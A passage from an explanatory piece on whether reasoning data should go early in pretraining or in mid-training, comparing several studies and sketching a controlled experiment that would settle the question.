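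The two pieces of advice therefore don't conflict on the present evidence. A developer can include varied reasoning data throughout pretraining and still save some of the best for mid-training, while the learning rate is high enough for the model to learn from them. None of these studies shows whether early or late placement is better when quantity, repetition and later RL are equal. The October 2026 experiments come closest because they fixed the quantity and avoided repetition, but they stopped before fine-tuning and RL. The controlled study of mid-training before RL by Zhang, Neubig and Yue doesn't answer the question either, because it varied how much mid-training the models got.

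The missing experiment would train several models on the same reasoning examples, showing each example once. One model would see them at the start of pretraining, another at the end, and another throughout. Each model would have its own tuned learning rate schedule, and all would then go through identical fine-tuning and RL. Their scores would probably differ by much less than Nvidia's 19 points, because moving or reordering the same data changed average scores by only a point or two in Luo and colleagues' experiments.
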